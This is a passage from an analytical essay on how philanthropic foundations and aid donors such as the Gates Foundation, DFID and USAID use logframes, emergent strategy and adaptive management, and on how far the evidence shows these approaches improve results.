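The common advice to use a theory of change to choose a few meaningful indicators may make indicator blindness worse. According to Cascadia Consulting Group, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation used to attach dozens of indicators to each grant and has been cutting them back in this way. That avoids a lot of wasted work, but an indicator chosen from a theory is unlikely to reveal something the theory left out. The Africa region of The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, tracks more than 100 indicators, partly to catch unexpected effects, and reports that the extra cost is minimal. A cheaper safeguard might be to keep the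 short list and periodically ask people on the ground what has surprised them.

### The case for emergent strategy

Some advisers concluded that foundations needed a different kind of strategy. In 1999 Mark Kramer and the business scholar Michael Porter urged foundations to set clear goals, frame a hypothesis about how to reach them and learn from the results. Fifteen years later, Kramer and two colleagues at the consultancy FSG wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this advice was not enough for the hardest problems (Kania, Kramer and Russell, 2014, *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World*).

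Kania and colleagues borrow the complexity theorist David Snowden's distinction between simple, complicated and complex problems. Building a hospital is simple because people know how to do it and can predict the cost. Developing a vaccine is complicated because it may take many attempts, but once someone finds the formula, others can repeat it. Improving the health of a whole population is complex because medicine, income, diet, family and social norms all affect it and one another. Kania and colleagues think conventional strategy works for simple and complicated problems, but that a funder facing a complex one can't reliably predict what its grants will do.

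For complex problems, they recommend "emergent strategy", a term from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg. The funder keeps a clear goal but expects its strategy to change. It develops the strategy with other organizations, looks for people, ideas or events that are already moving things toward that goal, and supports them. It also tries to strengthen the links between these organizations so solutions can come from any of them.

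Kania and colleagues' main example is the Rockefeller Foundation's work on impact investing, which seeks social benefits as well as a financial return. The foundation began a five-year, $42 million initiative in 2008 without a formal theory of change, though it agreed with others in the field on four broad outcomes, such as building the industry's infrastructure. In the first two years, it spent 70% of its funding on scaling up leading intermediaries, such as the investment fund Acumen. It later moved 75% of its funding to research, advocacy and platforms for collective action. It also turned from institutional investors to wealthy families, who seemed readier to experiment, and in 2010 it added work on public policy. Over four years, $6 billion of new capital went into impact investments, and Kania and colleagues say three-quarters of the growth could be tied directly to Rockefeller's efforts.

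Rockefeller adapted, but mostly by single-loop learning, since it changed how it pursued its four outcomes and kept the outcomes themselves. The larger purpose was to improve the lives of poor and vulnerable people, and the article offers no evidence on whether the investments did so. The adaptation therefore didn't address the assumption that most needed testing, which was that pursuing these outcomes would improve those lives. Kania and colleagues also chose a success to illustrate their own recommendation, so the case can't show how emergent strategies usually turn out.

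Emergent strategy also encourages the vagueness that Weiss warned about, but doesn't require it. Rockefeller's turn to wealthy families was a guess that could have been wrong. If the staff had written down how much they expected the families to invest, and by when, they could have tested the guess without giving up any flexibility.

The journal published several replies. Peter Frumkin found the central argument hard to disagree with, but said it relied on a straw man, a funder plodding towards its goals whatever happens. Darren Walker of the Ford Foundation thought philanthropy had become stuck in a false choice between being strategic and being undisciplined. Speich thought the article described complexity convincingly, but that its proposed strategy was not quite strategic. Edward Skloot praised the analysis but doubted that sorting problems into simple, complicated and complex helped much.

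The Rockefeller Foundation responded with an example from 1909, when its hookworm commission set out to eliminate the disease by working with doctors, churches, schools and the press. The commission had a definite goal but depended on many other organizations to reach it. Darling, Sparkes Guber and colleagues later summed up the debate as whether funders should declare outcomes or let them emerge from a collective effort. The hookworm case suggests that funders can declare the outcome and leave much of the method open.

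### The Gates Foundation's schools programs

The Gates Foundation changed its theory of how to improve American schools more than once. From about 2000 it paid to break up large high schools and open small ones, on the theory that pupils do better where adults know them well. In 2009 Bill Gates said that many of the small schools had not raised achievement significantly, and the foundation shifted its attention to teachers.

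Its main program on teaching, Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, began in the 2009–10 school year in three districts and four organizations that run charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently managed. According to Education Week's *An Expensive Experiment* (2018), the sites agreed to rate teachers by classroom observation and their pupils' progress, tailor training to the ratings, and use them in decisions about hiring, pay, tenure and dismissal.

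The program cost $575 million, of which the foundation paid $212 million. Most of the rest was local and federal money, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Staff time for the ratings was an additional cost, about $73 million in 2014–15 alone, according to Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*.

The foundation commissioned a six-year evaluation from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which worked with the American Institutes for Research. They compared the sites with similar ones outside the program, though the sites had not been randomly assigned. In an interim report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg (2016) found that five of the six estimates for achievement had recently risen after a few years of little or negative impact, which suggested that the reforms "might be on the way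 to having a positive effect".

The final report, by Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, found that the hoped-for gains had not come. With minor exceptions, achievement and dropout rates in 2014–15 were not dramatically better than at the comparison sites. Following the program's theory link by link, as in the apple example, helps to show where it broke:

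| Step in the theory | Result |
|---|---|
| Sites measure how effective teachers are | Every site did |
| Sites use the measures in decisions about staff | Every site did, to varying degrees |
| Teaching becomes more effective | No improvement found |
| Low-income minority pupils get more effective teachers | Not dramatically better than at similar sites |
| Achievement and graduation improve greatly | Goals not met |

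Inside Philanthropy's *It's One of the Biggest Failures Yet in K-12 Philanthropy* summarized the evaluation as finding no improvement in teachers' effectiveness or in the retention of the best ones. If that is right, rating teachers in this way did little to improve teaching, so the program barely tested whether much better teaching would raise achievement.

This also casts some doubt on an example Kania and colleagues took from schools. They classed improving teachers' performance as a complicated problem that enough research could solve, and said complexity began with raising achievement across a whole system. The Gates program seems to have failed at improving teachers' performance, which they considered the easier problem.

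Stecher and colleagues list several possible explanations: incomplete implementation, outside influences such as changes in state policy, too little time, a flawed theory, or some combination. State policy could have hidden a real effect if it pushed the comparison schools towards similar reforms. Education Next's *What Have We Learned from the Gates-Funded Teacher Evaluation Reforms?* argues that the report matters most for what it revealed about implementation.

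One of the implementation problems looks like a defensive routine. EdSurge's *The Gates Foundation Spent $200M Trying to Improve Teacher Performance* (2018) quotes the evaluators' suggestion that some principals avoided giving low ratings because the results affected tenure and dismissal. Argyris had warned in 1977 that people who feel threatened by an information system may send "doctored information upward". If the ratings were too generous for this reason, better training for principals would not have solved the problem. The theory needed revising because it assumed that principals would give honest ratings even when those ratings decided whether a colleague kept her job.

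The move from small schools to teaching was double-loop learning in one sense, since the foundation changed its mind about what was holding pupils back. But it kept the more basic assumption that a funder could pick one main cause, work on it at a few sites and get dramatic results. Stecher and colleagues question this assumption when they say that a near-exclusive focus on teaching may not be enough, and that early childhood education, family support and other factors may also need attention.

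By then the foundation was already changing course. Inside Philanthropy reports that Bill Gates told a council of big-city school districts about the change in the fall of 2017. The foundation went on to fund networks of schools that developed their own solutions to local problems. This comes closer to revising the basic assumption, because it gave the schools more say over the remedy. The final report appeared the following June, so it can't have prompted the announcement, but earlier results may have. The foundation deserves credit for commissioning a study that made the foundation's own failure so public.

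## The logframe: accountability against adaptation

The Gates Foundation could change its mind about schools without asking a donor's permission. A charity or contractor that spends a government's aid money has less freedom, because it usually has to agree to a logframe, a table of what the program will deliver, how delivery will be checked, and what else has to happen for the program to succeed. *Logical Frameworks* (Gasper, 2000) found that nearly all aid funders used logframes by then and most required them. INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2015) calls the logframe the best-known and most hotly debated planning tool in international development. A main complaint is that it stops programs from changing course.

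### Where it came from

In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) hired consultants to examine how it evaluated its projects. *The Logical Framework* (1979), a manual by their firm, Practical Concepts Incorporated, describes three problems they found. Plans were too vague to compare with results. Managers justified projects by their ultimate benefits but thought too much was outside their control to be held responsible for those benefits, so they ended up responsible for nothing. Without agreed targets, evaluators judged projects by their own ideas of what was good, and people argued about those ideas instead of improving the projects.

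The consultants, chiefly Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner, designed the logframe as a remedy. USAID tested it in 1970 and was using it in 30 country programs by the end of 1971. Canada's aid agency decided in 1975 to apply it worldwide, and Britain's adopted it in 1986. Some histories, including a literature review by Japan's aid agency, JICA (2018), trace the logframe to American military planning and then to NASA. That account may have come from the manual, which says only that its ideas drew on experience with early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine.

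The manual describes a project as "a set of interlocking hypotheses" and was meant to get evaluators to ask what plan was most realistic given the evidence, rather than who was to blame. The logframe was therefore supposed to encourage people to revise their plans, although critics accuse it of blocking revision.

### A filled-in example

The original logframe has four rows, which people read from the bottom up: inputs, outputs, purpose and goal. The purpose and the goal are both outcomes, but the goal is more distant. The first column describes each level, the second gives indicators of success, the third says where the evidence will come from, and the fourth lists assumptions about things the program doesn't control. The logic that links the rows is:

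If the inputs are in place and the input assumptions hold, then the program will produce the outputs.

If it produces the outputs and the output assumptions hold, then it will achieve the purpose.

If it achieves the purpose and the purpose assumptions hold, then it will contribute to the goal.

Here is a logframe for the tutoring charity, supposing that it gives 50 pupils two hours of tutoring a week for 40 weeks:

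| Level | Description | Indicator | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pupils do better in their exams | 30 of the 50 pass at sixteen | Exam results | |
| Purpose | Pupils read better | 40 of the 50 read at the level expected for their age by July | Reading tests in September and July | Better reading helps in other subjects; the gain lasts four years |
| Outputs | Trained students tutor pupils | 4,000 hours of tutoring by July | Tutors' timesheets | Pupils turn up; a weekend's training is enough; two sessions a week are enough |
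| Inputs | Recruit, train and place 25 students | $120,000 spent | Accounts | Students volunteer; schools provide rooms |

An indicator for one row can't also be used for the row above it. The manual says that designers often break this rule, for example by citing a new school building as proof of better education. Likewise, the charity's timesheets can't show that anyone's reading has improved.

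The manual also compares the table to a contract. The outputs and their indicators are the deliverables, so the charity has to provide 4,000 hours by July or show why it couldn't. The inputs are what each side promises to contribute. The purpose and the goal record why they made the agreement. The charity must do whatever a reasonable person would do to achieve the purpose, but isn't liable if it fails. The assumptions work like a clause that excuses failures the charity couldn't prevent, so if schools provide only half the rooms, the funder should expect fewer hours.

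According to the manual, a reasonable person would change the outputs or add to them when the purpose requires it. If the tutors discover that many pupils can't see the page clearly, the charity should start arranging eye tests, even though the contract mentions only tutoring.

Many agencies used the table differently. Gasper describes a habit that critics named "lock-frame", in which staff filled the boxes with relevant-sounding information and never updated them. USAID reviewers were already reporting such problems in the 1980s. In 1994 a British aid official complained that staff completed the boxes at the last minute to secure funding. The German agency GTZ developed a more participatory version, with workshops for everyone involved, but people came to treat its tables as blueprints too.

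### Does it block revision?

Critics of the logframe argue that it hinders adaptation because donors fix the targets before the team understands the problem, then tie payment and reporting to those targets. As a result, they argue, staff defend the plan even after they have stopped believing in it.

The first premise is often true of outputs. *Adaptive programming in practice* (Derbyshire and Donovan, 2016) explains that donors usually require detailed budgets and staffing plans from bidders and then hold the winner to them. But a team may learn something that makes its targets irrelevant. A briefing note from ODI, a British think tank, gives the example of a health program in a war zone that begins by training staff to cope with violent attacks. If it later decides to work with armed groups to prevent the attacks, measures of how well staff cope would no longer show whether the program is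 working. The premise is weaker for outcomes, because the charity can know that it wants pupils to read better long before it knows how to achieve that.

Reporting does tend to follow the targets. Donovan was program manager of LASER, a legal reform program funded by Britain's DFID. Every quarter LASER had to account for its spending by output, country, milestone and type of resource. Its work often meant building trust over months, so a quarter's spending might have little to do with that quarter's results, and explaining the mismatch could take staff a lot of time.

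Depending on the contract, a donor may simply pay for staff time and expenses, or it may pay only when the program meets an agreed target. Under the second arrangement, called payment by results, the effect on revision depends on which row of the logframe the target comes from.

Suppose a funder pays the tutoring charity $30 for each hour of tutoring, or $120,000 for all 4,000 hours. The charity loses $3,000 for every hundred hours it replaces with eye tests, so it has a reason to keep tutoring children who need glasses. If the funder instead pays $3,000 for each of 40 pupils who read at the expected level, the total is the same and the charity gains by buying the glasses. But the charity must then wait until July for its money, and a flu outbreak may reduce the amount it receives.

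Derbyshire and Donovan report that payment by results can discourage the risk-taking an adaptive program needs, and that it favors large companies, which can afford to wait for their money. The program that followed SAVI, a DFID program in Nigeria, graded its payment targets by risk. The lowest-risk targets were activities within the contractor's control. The highest-risk targets were outcomes that also depended on local partners and outside events, and the contractor had to reach these only later. A World Bank blog post describes a health program in Nigeria that gave its facilitating firm a performance-based contract and judged the approach mainly by six state-wide outcomes, such as immunization rates. These arrangements show that payment by results doesn't have to tie a program to its original activities, but they don't show that it improves results.

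The third premise has some support from The Asia Foundation, where staff hesitated to change their theories partly because doing so could cause trouble with the donor. Even in SAVI, which encouraged people to learn from failure, staff and partners found it hard to admit. But staff don't always defend the plan. LASER halted a large impact evaluation that was going badly and moved the money to other work, although the evaluation might have produced better evidence than the program's own reports.

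So the argument works against a logframe when its outputs are fixed and payments depend on them, but it doesn't show that a team can't revise a logframe.

### What a fixed standard protects

If the charity could change any cell of its logframe at will, it could lower its reading target from 40 pupils to 15 in June and report in July that it had met the target. The taxpayers funding the tutoring could not tell this from success. USAID was in roughly this position in 1969, when nobody could compare results with a clear plan. USAID's *The Logical Framework* (2012) still defended the logframe partly because budgets were tight and projects had to show measurable results.

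A logframe also helps with two of the six tests for a disciplined revision, because it dates the theory and specifies what result would count as falling short. No Lean Season was weakest at specifying that result, and a numerical indicator would have forced Evidence Action to address this.

Wild, Booth and Valters (2017), in *Putting theory into practice*, a study of DFID, reply that taxpayers are better served by programs that start small and stop funding whatever isn't working than by large investments planned in advance. They also cite a 2015 review by Britain's aid watchdog, which suggested that DFID's focus on results may have led it to favor measurable quick wins over lasting effects. Both points are good reasons not to fix the outputs, but they don't justify letting a program redefine success halfway through. Wild and colleagues themselves want the goals agreed in advance and only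 the means left open.

### SAVI: stable outcomes, changing outputs

The State Accountability and Voice Initiative (SAVI) tried this. DFID spent £34.7 million on it between 2008 and 2016. It worked in ten Nigerian states, helping citizens' groups, journalists and state legislators press their governments for better services. It offered these partners coaching, introductions and some seed money instead of large grants. In Lagos, a coalition that SAVI supported campaigned for a law protecting disabled people's rights, which the governor signed in 2012.

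SAVI began with a very basic logframe because DFID had split the program off from a larger one late in the design. Staff filled in the logframe during the first months and kept revising it. By the end it was in its 14th official version, about one every seven months. A few "bedrock" indicators stayed the same throughout. Barr (2015), in *Monitoring and Evaluating Flexible and Adaptive Programming*, places them at the level of outcomes, while Derbyshire and Donovan describe them as impact indicators, one level higher. In either case, they sat above the outputs, so the program had fixed measures of success while its outputs changed. For the tutoring charity, a bedrock indicator could be the number of pupils reading at the expected level, but not hours of tutoring, which are an output.

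SAVI also promised a target number of improvements without specifying them in advance. Its partners chose their own issues, and staff later documented what the state government had done and how the partners had contributed. ODI's *The SAVI programme in Nigeria* lists DFID's willingness to judge results in retrospect among the conditions that made this approach possible.

Counting improvements afterwards can credit a program with changes that would have happened without it. Suppose citizens' groups in ten states each raise ten issues, and state governments would have acted on one issue in ten anyway. Ten improvements would follow even if the program had no effect, so meeting a target of ten would not show that it worked. SAVI guarded against this by counting a result only if there was evidence that its partners had contributed, and Barr says it was wary of claiming credit for whatever happened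 next. The count is therefore only as reliable as that evidence, which SAVI's own staff collected.

Outsiders had some control over the revisions. DFID and external reviewers discussed the targets with SAVI's managers every year, and from 2011 the same team carried out the reviews, so it would have remembered the earlier targets. DFID's final grade for the program, an A+, is encouraging, but SAVI's staff had played a central part in choosing the indicators.

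### LASER: logframes inside a logframe

LASER (Legal Assistance for Economic Reform) was a smaller program, costing £4.3 million from 2014 to 2017. It advised governments and courts in eight countries on commercial law. It had one overarching logframe for DFID and a "nested" logframe for each of the five countries where it did most of its work.

The overarching logframe set how many "stories of change" LASER had to produce as outcomes, and how many "major" and "moderate" results from an agreed menu as outputs, but not in which countries. In Kenya, for example, LASER recommended changes to a $120 million World Bank project that let the courts use money they were in danger of losing. In Somaliland it helped with trade negotiations, work nobody had planned. In its first two years LASER amended the overarching logframe twice, both times as recommended in an annual review, and the nested ones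 11 times, about once a year for each country.

Two-thirds of LASER's contract price depended on milestones, and DFID paid the rest for staff time and other inputs. LASER and DFID agreed on milestones only six months ahead, so they could reflect what the team had just learned. This let DFID question every six months whether the program was still ambitious enough. LASER could also propose work it had nearly finished as new milestones, and DFID's scrutiny was the main protection against that.

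The arrangement took a lot of work. Each new set of milestones required a contract amendment, and DFID had to approve every change to a nested logframe. LASER's managers spoke to the responsible DFID official several times a week, and even more often in the first year. Derbyshire and Donovan argue that better results justified the extra management, but they worked for the two programs and did not compare them with similar programs run conventionally. Their report is good evidence that a donor can let a program revise its logframe often, but much weaker evidence that the revisions helped.

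### Making the search for a solution the output

In an annex to their study, Wild and colleagues go further and present a model logframe with only one output, a rigorous procedure for trying out several strategies, one after another or at the same time. The purpose remains concrete, such as passing a law that helps road-building firms grow, and the people involved agree on it during the program's first phase.

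The indicators describe a good procedure. Each strategy needs a timeline, success criteria agreed in advance and its own small theory of change. If a strategy fails, the team must move promptly to its next best guess. A "critical friend" who isn't involved in running the program attends monitoring meetings every six months, and independent assessors appointed by DFID review the program every year.

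The tutoring charity would remove the 4,000 hours from its outputs row. It might instead promise to try tutoring until February, continue if at least 20 pupils have reached the expected level, and otherwise test everyone's eyesight. The purpose would still be that 40 pupils read at that level by July.

This logframe also contains a hypothesis, which Wild and colleagues list among its assumptions, that failing fast and adapting will lead the team to something that works. This could be false, because there may be no affordable solution or the effects may take too long to appear for a team to learn from them in a few months. Their report doesn't settle the question, since they say they did not robustly assess the DFID programs they discuss.

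### Can a program fail at learning?

The model logframe is one way to carry out Valters's proposal that donors hold programs accountable for how much they learn and adapt. The danger is that donors set a test every program can pass. LASER set aside a large part of its budget for learning and influencing others. Derbyshire and Donovan put the share at 35%, and an article by one of its contractors, Bond's *What "putting learning at the centre" looks like in practice* (2017), puts it at 28%. LASER also had payment milestones for documenting and sharing what it learned. Derbyshire and Donovan say this requirement made staff stop and think, but a team can publish a paper on its lessons without changing anything it does.

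Counting revisions is no better, because fourteen versions of a logframe might come from a team that is learning or one that is drifting. A donor who rewarded revisions would also penalize a program whose first plan was right, since it would have little to revise.

A stricter test would look at how the program made each decision. It would fail a program that:

1. started a strategy without writing down what would count as success, and by when;
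2. continued a strategy that had missed its criteria, without recording a reason;
3. changed course without evidence, or against it; or
4. dropped a strategy without recording what went wrong.

An assessor could check most of this from dated documents. The fourth point addresses a concern Barr reports from a DFID meeting: evaluators in adaptive programs may be so busy choosing indicators for the next approach that they never examine the discarded one. A program could still pass by setting easy criteria, so someone outside the program has to approve them, and the donor has to be willing to withhold money when a program fails.

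People at the same meeting worried that funders might not know when to stop an adaptive program. Funders can't decide this by testing whether the program learns, because a program can learn well and achieve nothing. If the tutoring charity tries tutoring, then glasses, then help for parents, and drops each one on time and for good reasons, it passes the learning test every year. But if only 12 pupils read at the expected level after the third July, the funder should probably give the money to someone else.

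## Adaptive management inside aid agencies

SAVI and LASER could keep rewriting their logframes because a few officials at DFID let them. Reformers at DFID and USAID wanted to make this ordinary practice. They called it adaptive management, which means changing a program's plan in response to what people learn while running it. Both agencies adopted parts of it in the 2010s. Britain merged DFID into its Foreign Office in 2020, and the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

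### Salmon and the price of an experiment

Adaptive management comes from ecology. In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), C. S. Holling and his colleagues argued that nobody can predict how an ecosystem will respond to a dam or a fishing quota well enough to rely only on a study done beforehand, so managers have to keep learning after the decision. Carl Walters, who had worked with Holling in British Columbia, developed the theory in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986) and distinguished between passive and active adaptive management.

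A passive manager acts as if the model that best fits the data were right, and updates it as new data arrive. An active manager also takes some actions to learn from them, even if this means worse results in the short term.

Take an invented salmon fishery that catches 2 million fish a year and always leaves about the same number to spawn. Biologists think it 70% likely that the river is full, so that extra spawners would produce no extra fish. There is a 30% chance that doubling the spawners would raise the catch to 3 million a year. The records can't settle this because the number of spawners has hardly varied. A passive manager goes with the likelier model, leaves the number alone, and so never gets the data that could prove the model wrong. An active manager lets more fish spawn for a few years and gives up 2 million fish in total to find out. If the fishery then has 20 years left to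 benefit and the answer is clear, the expected gain is:

0.3 × 1 million × 20 − 2 million = 4 million fish

With only three years left, the same experiment would lose 1.1 million fish on average. Aid programs often last three to five years, so a single program may have little reason to experiment, even when its donor will be funding similar work for decades and would gain a lot from the answer.

The tutoring charity would be passive if it gave every pupil two sessions a week and reconsidered after a bad year, and active if it used a lottery to give half the pupils a third session from the start.

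### How aid took it up

The aid field had its own version of the idea by the early 1980s. Wild and colleagues trace it to David Korten, who in 1980 called for a "learning process" in place of blueprints, and to Dennis Rondinelli. In *Development Projects as Policy Experiments* (1983), Rondinelli proposed that agencies start with small experimental projects, move on to pilots and demonstrations, and only then build large projects. Several case studies from the period showed rigid plans ending in expensive failures. Interest in the approach faded when donors moved from running projects to funding governments' budgets directly, and it revived when they returned to projects.

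The best-known modern method is problem-driven iterative adaptation, or PDIA, which Matt Andrews and Lant Pritchett of Harvard and Michael Woolcock of the World Bank set out in 2013. They were reacting to what they call isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the look of a successful institution without acquiring its abilities. A country whose clinics keep running out of medicines might pass a model procurement law, satisfy its donors and still have empty shelves. Under PDIA, the people responsible for the clinics would instead work through roughly these steps:

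1. They agree on a problem that matters to them, here the empty shelves, and on what solving it would look like.
2. They break the problem into causes by asking why each one occurs. Perhaps the trucks arrive late because nobody pays the drivers on time.
3. For each cause, they ask whether they have the authority, the support and the ability to do something about it, and begin where they do.
4. They try several ideas on a small scale, including things that already work in some neighboring district.
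5. Every few weeks they review what happened, adjust and try again, and they use early successes to win permission for bigger changes.

In 2014 a network of practitioners published the *Doing Development Differently Manifesto*. Its six principles contain many of the same ideas. Local people should define the problems, and reformers should build support at every level and work through local conveners. Programs should combine design and delivery in rapid cycles, make "small bets", pursue the promising ones and drop the rest, and aim for solutions that have a real effect.

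People soon used "adaptive" for several different things. *Learning to make a difference* (Booth, Balfe and colleagues, 2018) describes a common type of program as a "flexible blueprint", which changes when outside circumstances change but not when its own strategy is failing. The tutoring charity is being flexible if it moves its sessions online when a flood closes the schools, and adapting if it tries something else because pupils attend regularly but learn nothing. *Putting learning at the centre* (Valters, Cummings and Nixon, 2016) recognizes the same distinction but uses "adaptive programming" for both. This makes the evidence harder to weigh, because a study of adaptive programs may turn out to be mostly about flexible ones.

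### DFID's Smart Rules

DFID began a five-month review of its procedures in April 2013, after growing complaints that they were burdensome and complex. Staff drafting the case for a new program reportedly had to consult 120 documents totaling thousands of pages. The review concluded that DFID needed less paperwork and more flexible programs, and that staff needed the confidence to use their judgment. In mid-2014 DFID replaced its old manuals with the Smart Rules, which reduced about 200 compliance steps to 37 rules.

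The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the watchdog for British aid, examined the Smart Rules within months. According to ICAI's *Rapid Review of DFID's Smart Rules*, 30 of the 37 rules mention the Senior Responsible Owner, the official who answers for a program. This made it clearer who could decide to change course, though bigger decisions, such as adding money, were still made at a higher level. Staff in country offices told ICAI they liked the greater flexibility.

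ICAI was less sure that staff would know how to use this discretion. DFID had meant the rules to leave room for it but explained little about where it applied, and the text contained many "musts" beyond the 37 rules. Only three rules were listed under delivery, and the ten principles at the front mentioned neither learning nor the people the aid was for. ICAI also worried that the Senior Responsible Owner might simply become the person blamed for failures, which would encourage caution.

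Staff turnover was also a problem. DFID officials changed posts often, so a program could have several Senior Responsible Owners in its lifetime, and handovers were incomplete. An official who arrives in year three may not know why the team dropped its first strategy, and might propose it again. ICAI suggested using each program's delivery plan as a diary of actions and the reasons for them, which is close to what the fifth test of a disciplined revision requires.

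ICAI did its review quickly, using documents and interviews. The review is useful for understanding what the rules permitted, but it came too early to show whether programs performed better under them.

### Approval, procurement and LearnAdapt

By 2017 DFID had found it fairly easy to design flexible programs but much harder to commit in advance to experiments. Wild and colleagues wanted changes to approval and procurement. They asked officials to object to a design if its aims or methods were unclear, but not because it didn't promise certainty.

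Competitive tendering makes adaptive management difficult. An agency will find it much harder to compare bids to find out what helps pupils read than bids to deliver 4,000 hours of tutoring. Procurement law also restricts how far a public body can change a contract after signing it, because a losing bidder can complain that it competed for different work.

DFID's main attempt to deal with obstacles like these was LearnAdapt, which ran from April 2017 to November 2020 with ODI and three other organizations. Its staff wrote guidance for DFID, advised country offices and built an internal network of people interested in working this way. Laws, Pett and colleagues (2021), in *LearnAdapt*, report that many senior officials regarded adaptive programs as risky and unproven, and that DFID's results system favored short-term numbers that could be attributed to a single program. Annual reviews also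 held contractors to targets set at the start of the program, so a program could be marked down for changing course even though the Smart Rules allowed it.

LearnAdapt instead asked whether a program was using what it learned, contributing to meaningful change, and still fit for purpose. These questions suit an adaptive program better, though a reviewer who wanted to be polite could answer yes to all of them. Laws and colleagues also cite case studies in which making programs accountable for learning removed the perverse incentives of preset targets. One of LearnAdapt's partners carried out those case studies, and Laws and colleagues were writing about their own program, so their account is more persuasive about the obstacles than the successes.

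### Collaborating, Learning and Adapting at USAID

USAID called its version Collaborating, Learning and Adapting, or CLA. In 2016 the agency wrote it into the policy that governed how country offices planned and ran their programs. Staff were to coordinate with others working on the same problem, decide what they needed to learn, hold regular "pause and reflect" sessions and change their programs accordingly. USAID also tried developmental evaluation, in which an evaluator works inside the team.

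A program manager who became convinced in one of these sessions that a project should change could easily make small adjustments within the terms of the award. Only a contracting officer, or an agreement officer for grants, could amend those terms. Any change to the scope or budget therefore needed the signature of someone who may not have attended the session and whose job was to protect the government's money.

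Learning was also harder than the policy implied. A former USAID senior economist wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review about often designing programs from a skimmed World Bank report, despite the agency's decades of experience. When $100 million meant for Pakistan was moved to regional work, the deadline for designing a new trade program left barely any time to think.

Local partners also had an incentive to tell USAID what it wanted to hear. Truthdig's *Was USAID Really Neocolonial?* (2026), an essay by a former officer with 14 years at the agency, reports that USAID graded proposals partly on past performance with donor money. Organizations mastered the agency's monitoring software and hired consultants who knew its jargon. This is one person's view, but Valters found the same incentive at The Asia Foundation.

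USAID's evidence on whether CLA helped came partly from an annual competition for the best examples, in which staff and contractors described how CLA had improved their work. These accounts can show how a team came to change its mind, but not how often CLA works, because teams it didn't help had little reason to enter. If 200 teams adopted CLA and 20 did well through luck, USAID could still receive 20 encouraging and sincere entries. The agency also had a tool for measuring how mature a team's CLA was, but the teams rated themselves.

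### Honig's study of field discretion

The largest study in this area examines how much aid agencies let their field staff decide, which is slightly different from adaptive management. The political scientist Dan Honig uses the term "navigation by judgment" for projects driven more by the judgment of people on the ground than by central control or preset targets. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he describes a database of more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies in 180 countries over 40 years, and eight case studies of USAID and DFID projects in Liberia and South Africa.

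Honig (2018) argues in *When Reporting Undermines Performance* that tight control of field staff has both benefits and drawbacks. Field staff know things that headquarters doesn't, such as which minister is about to lose his job, and they can use this knowledge to help the project or themselves. Tight control prevents some abuse and some honest mistakes, but it also stops staff from acting on what they know, and they may eventually stop trying to find out. Local knowledge is worth more where conditions change unpredictably, so Honig expects control to do more harm there.

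To test this, Honig compared how the agencies' projects fared as countries became more fragile. Tight control was associated with worse performance, especially in unpredictable places. As conditions worsened, discretion limited the decline in projects' success but did not increase it. It "simply cushions the falls", he writes in a passage of his book quoted in Logan Cochrane's *Thought Provokers*. Discretion helped mainly with work that is hard to measure, such as improving how a ministry manages transport. For building roads or delivering vaccines, he is happy with targets and payment for meeting them.

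Two projects to improve municipal government in South Africa in the mid-2000s show what he means. USAID sent trainers to give sessions on set topics, such as managing debt, and counted attendees. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for long periods and let them work out what was needed. USAID met its targets, but its own staff were disappointed, and one long-serving municipal manager whose town had received both training and an adviser did not remember USAID at all. DFID's advisers achieved some changes, and the national government later used the project as a model for its own program.

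Devpolicy Blog (2018) points out that Honig measures success by the agencies' own evaluations of their projects. Consistently generous scoring matters less here because he studies how the ratings change. If an agency always adds a point to its scores on a six-point scale, a true fall from 4 to 3 appears as a fall from 5 to 4, which is still one point. The comparison would be biased if some agencies became more generous as conditions got worse. Headquarters can check an attendance sheet more easily than an adviser's account of a better-run town hall, so staff with more discretion may also find it easier to overrate a struggling project. Their ratings could then fall less partly because of generous scoring.

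Honig also scores each agency as a whole for how much discretion it allows, so although his data cover thousands of projects, he is comparing nine organizations that differ in many other ways. USAID isn't one of the nine, and his evidence about it comes from the case studies.

A field officer with discretion might use it to adapt, testing ideas and dropping the bad ones, or she might keep doing what she has always done. Honig's results support giving the people who see the evidence the power to change the plan, which is the third of the six tests, but they don't show whether those people wrote down a theory or checked it.

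This leaves the problem of accountability, since DFID's advisers in South Africa more or less set their own goals and reported on their own performance. Honig suggests reviews by peers, like the ones in which doctors discuss an operation that went wrong. He also describes a director at the Hewlett Foundation who judges her program officers on the quality of their reasoning and uses numbers as one input. Both ideas depend on a competent reviewer and a good deal of trust. According to Honig, agencies that feel politically insecure are the least likely to extend that trust, because they need figures to show legislators.

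### Three adaptive programs

Angela Christie and Duncan Green studied adaptation more directly in three large DFID governance programs in Myanmar, Nigeria and Tanzania, where politics was unpredictable and civil society groups were losing their freedoms. Green (2019) summarizes their findings in *What have we learned from a close look*.

In these programs, frontline staff responded to events from day to day, while senior managers in the program office reviewed patterns over longer periods and changed the plan. The responsible official at the donor had to account for the money while protecting the program's freedom to change course. A political shock, a new boss or a serious failure could bring back command and control, even though programs most need to adapt at those moments.

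Christie and Green concluded, with qualifications, that adaptive management had produced results. The programs in Myanmar and Nigeria had tangible successes, and the one in Tanzania adjusted to a major political shock that might have caused a more rigid program to fail. But there was no rigid program to compare it with, and Green acknowledges the difficulty. Showing that adaptation works requires showing that results were better than they would have been without it, and the programs' results frameworks captured very little of the adaptation. Green introduces the study with some trepidation because colleagues had recently complained about flaky case studies being used in place of evidence.

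Other reviews are similarly cautious. Booth and colleagues call the direct evidence of better outcomes "patchy". They examined a program that Christian Aid Ireland ran through local partners in seven countries. After the first year, flexible adjustments were still more common than real adaptation.

A donor funding similar work in 40 districts could get better evidence by randomly choosing 20 that must keep their original plans, letting the other 20 revise theirs, and measuring the same outcomes in all 40. Donors routinely impose fixed plans, so the comparison group would not be unusual. This design would suit schools or clinics better than national politics, where there is only one parliament. None of the studies discussed here had such a comparison.

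### What outlived the agencies

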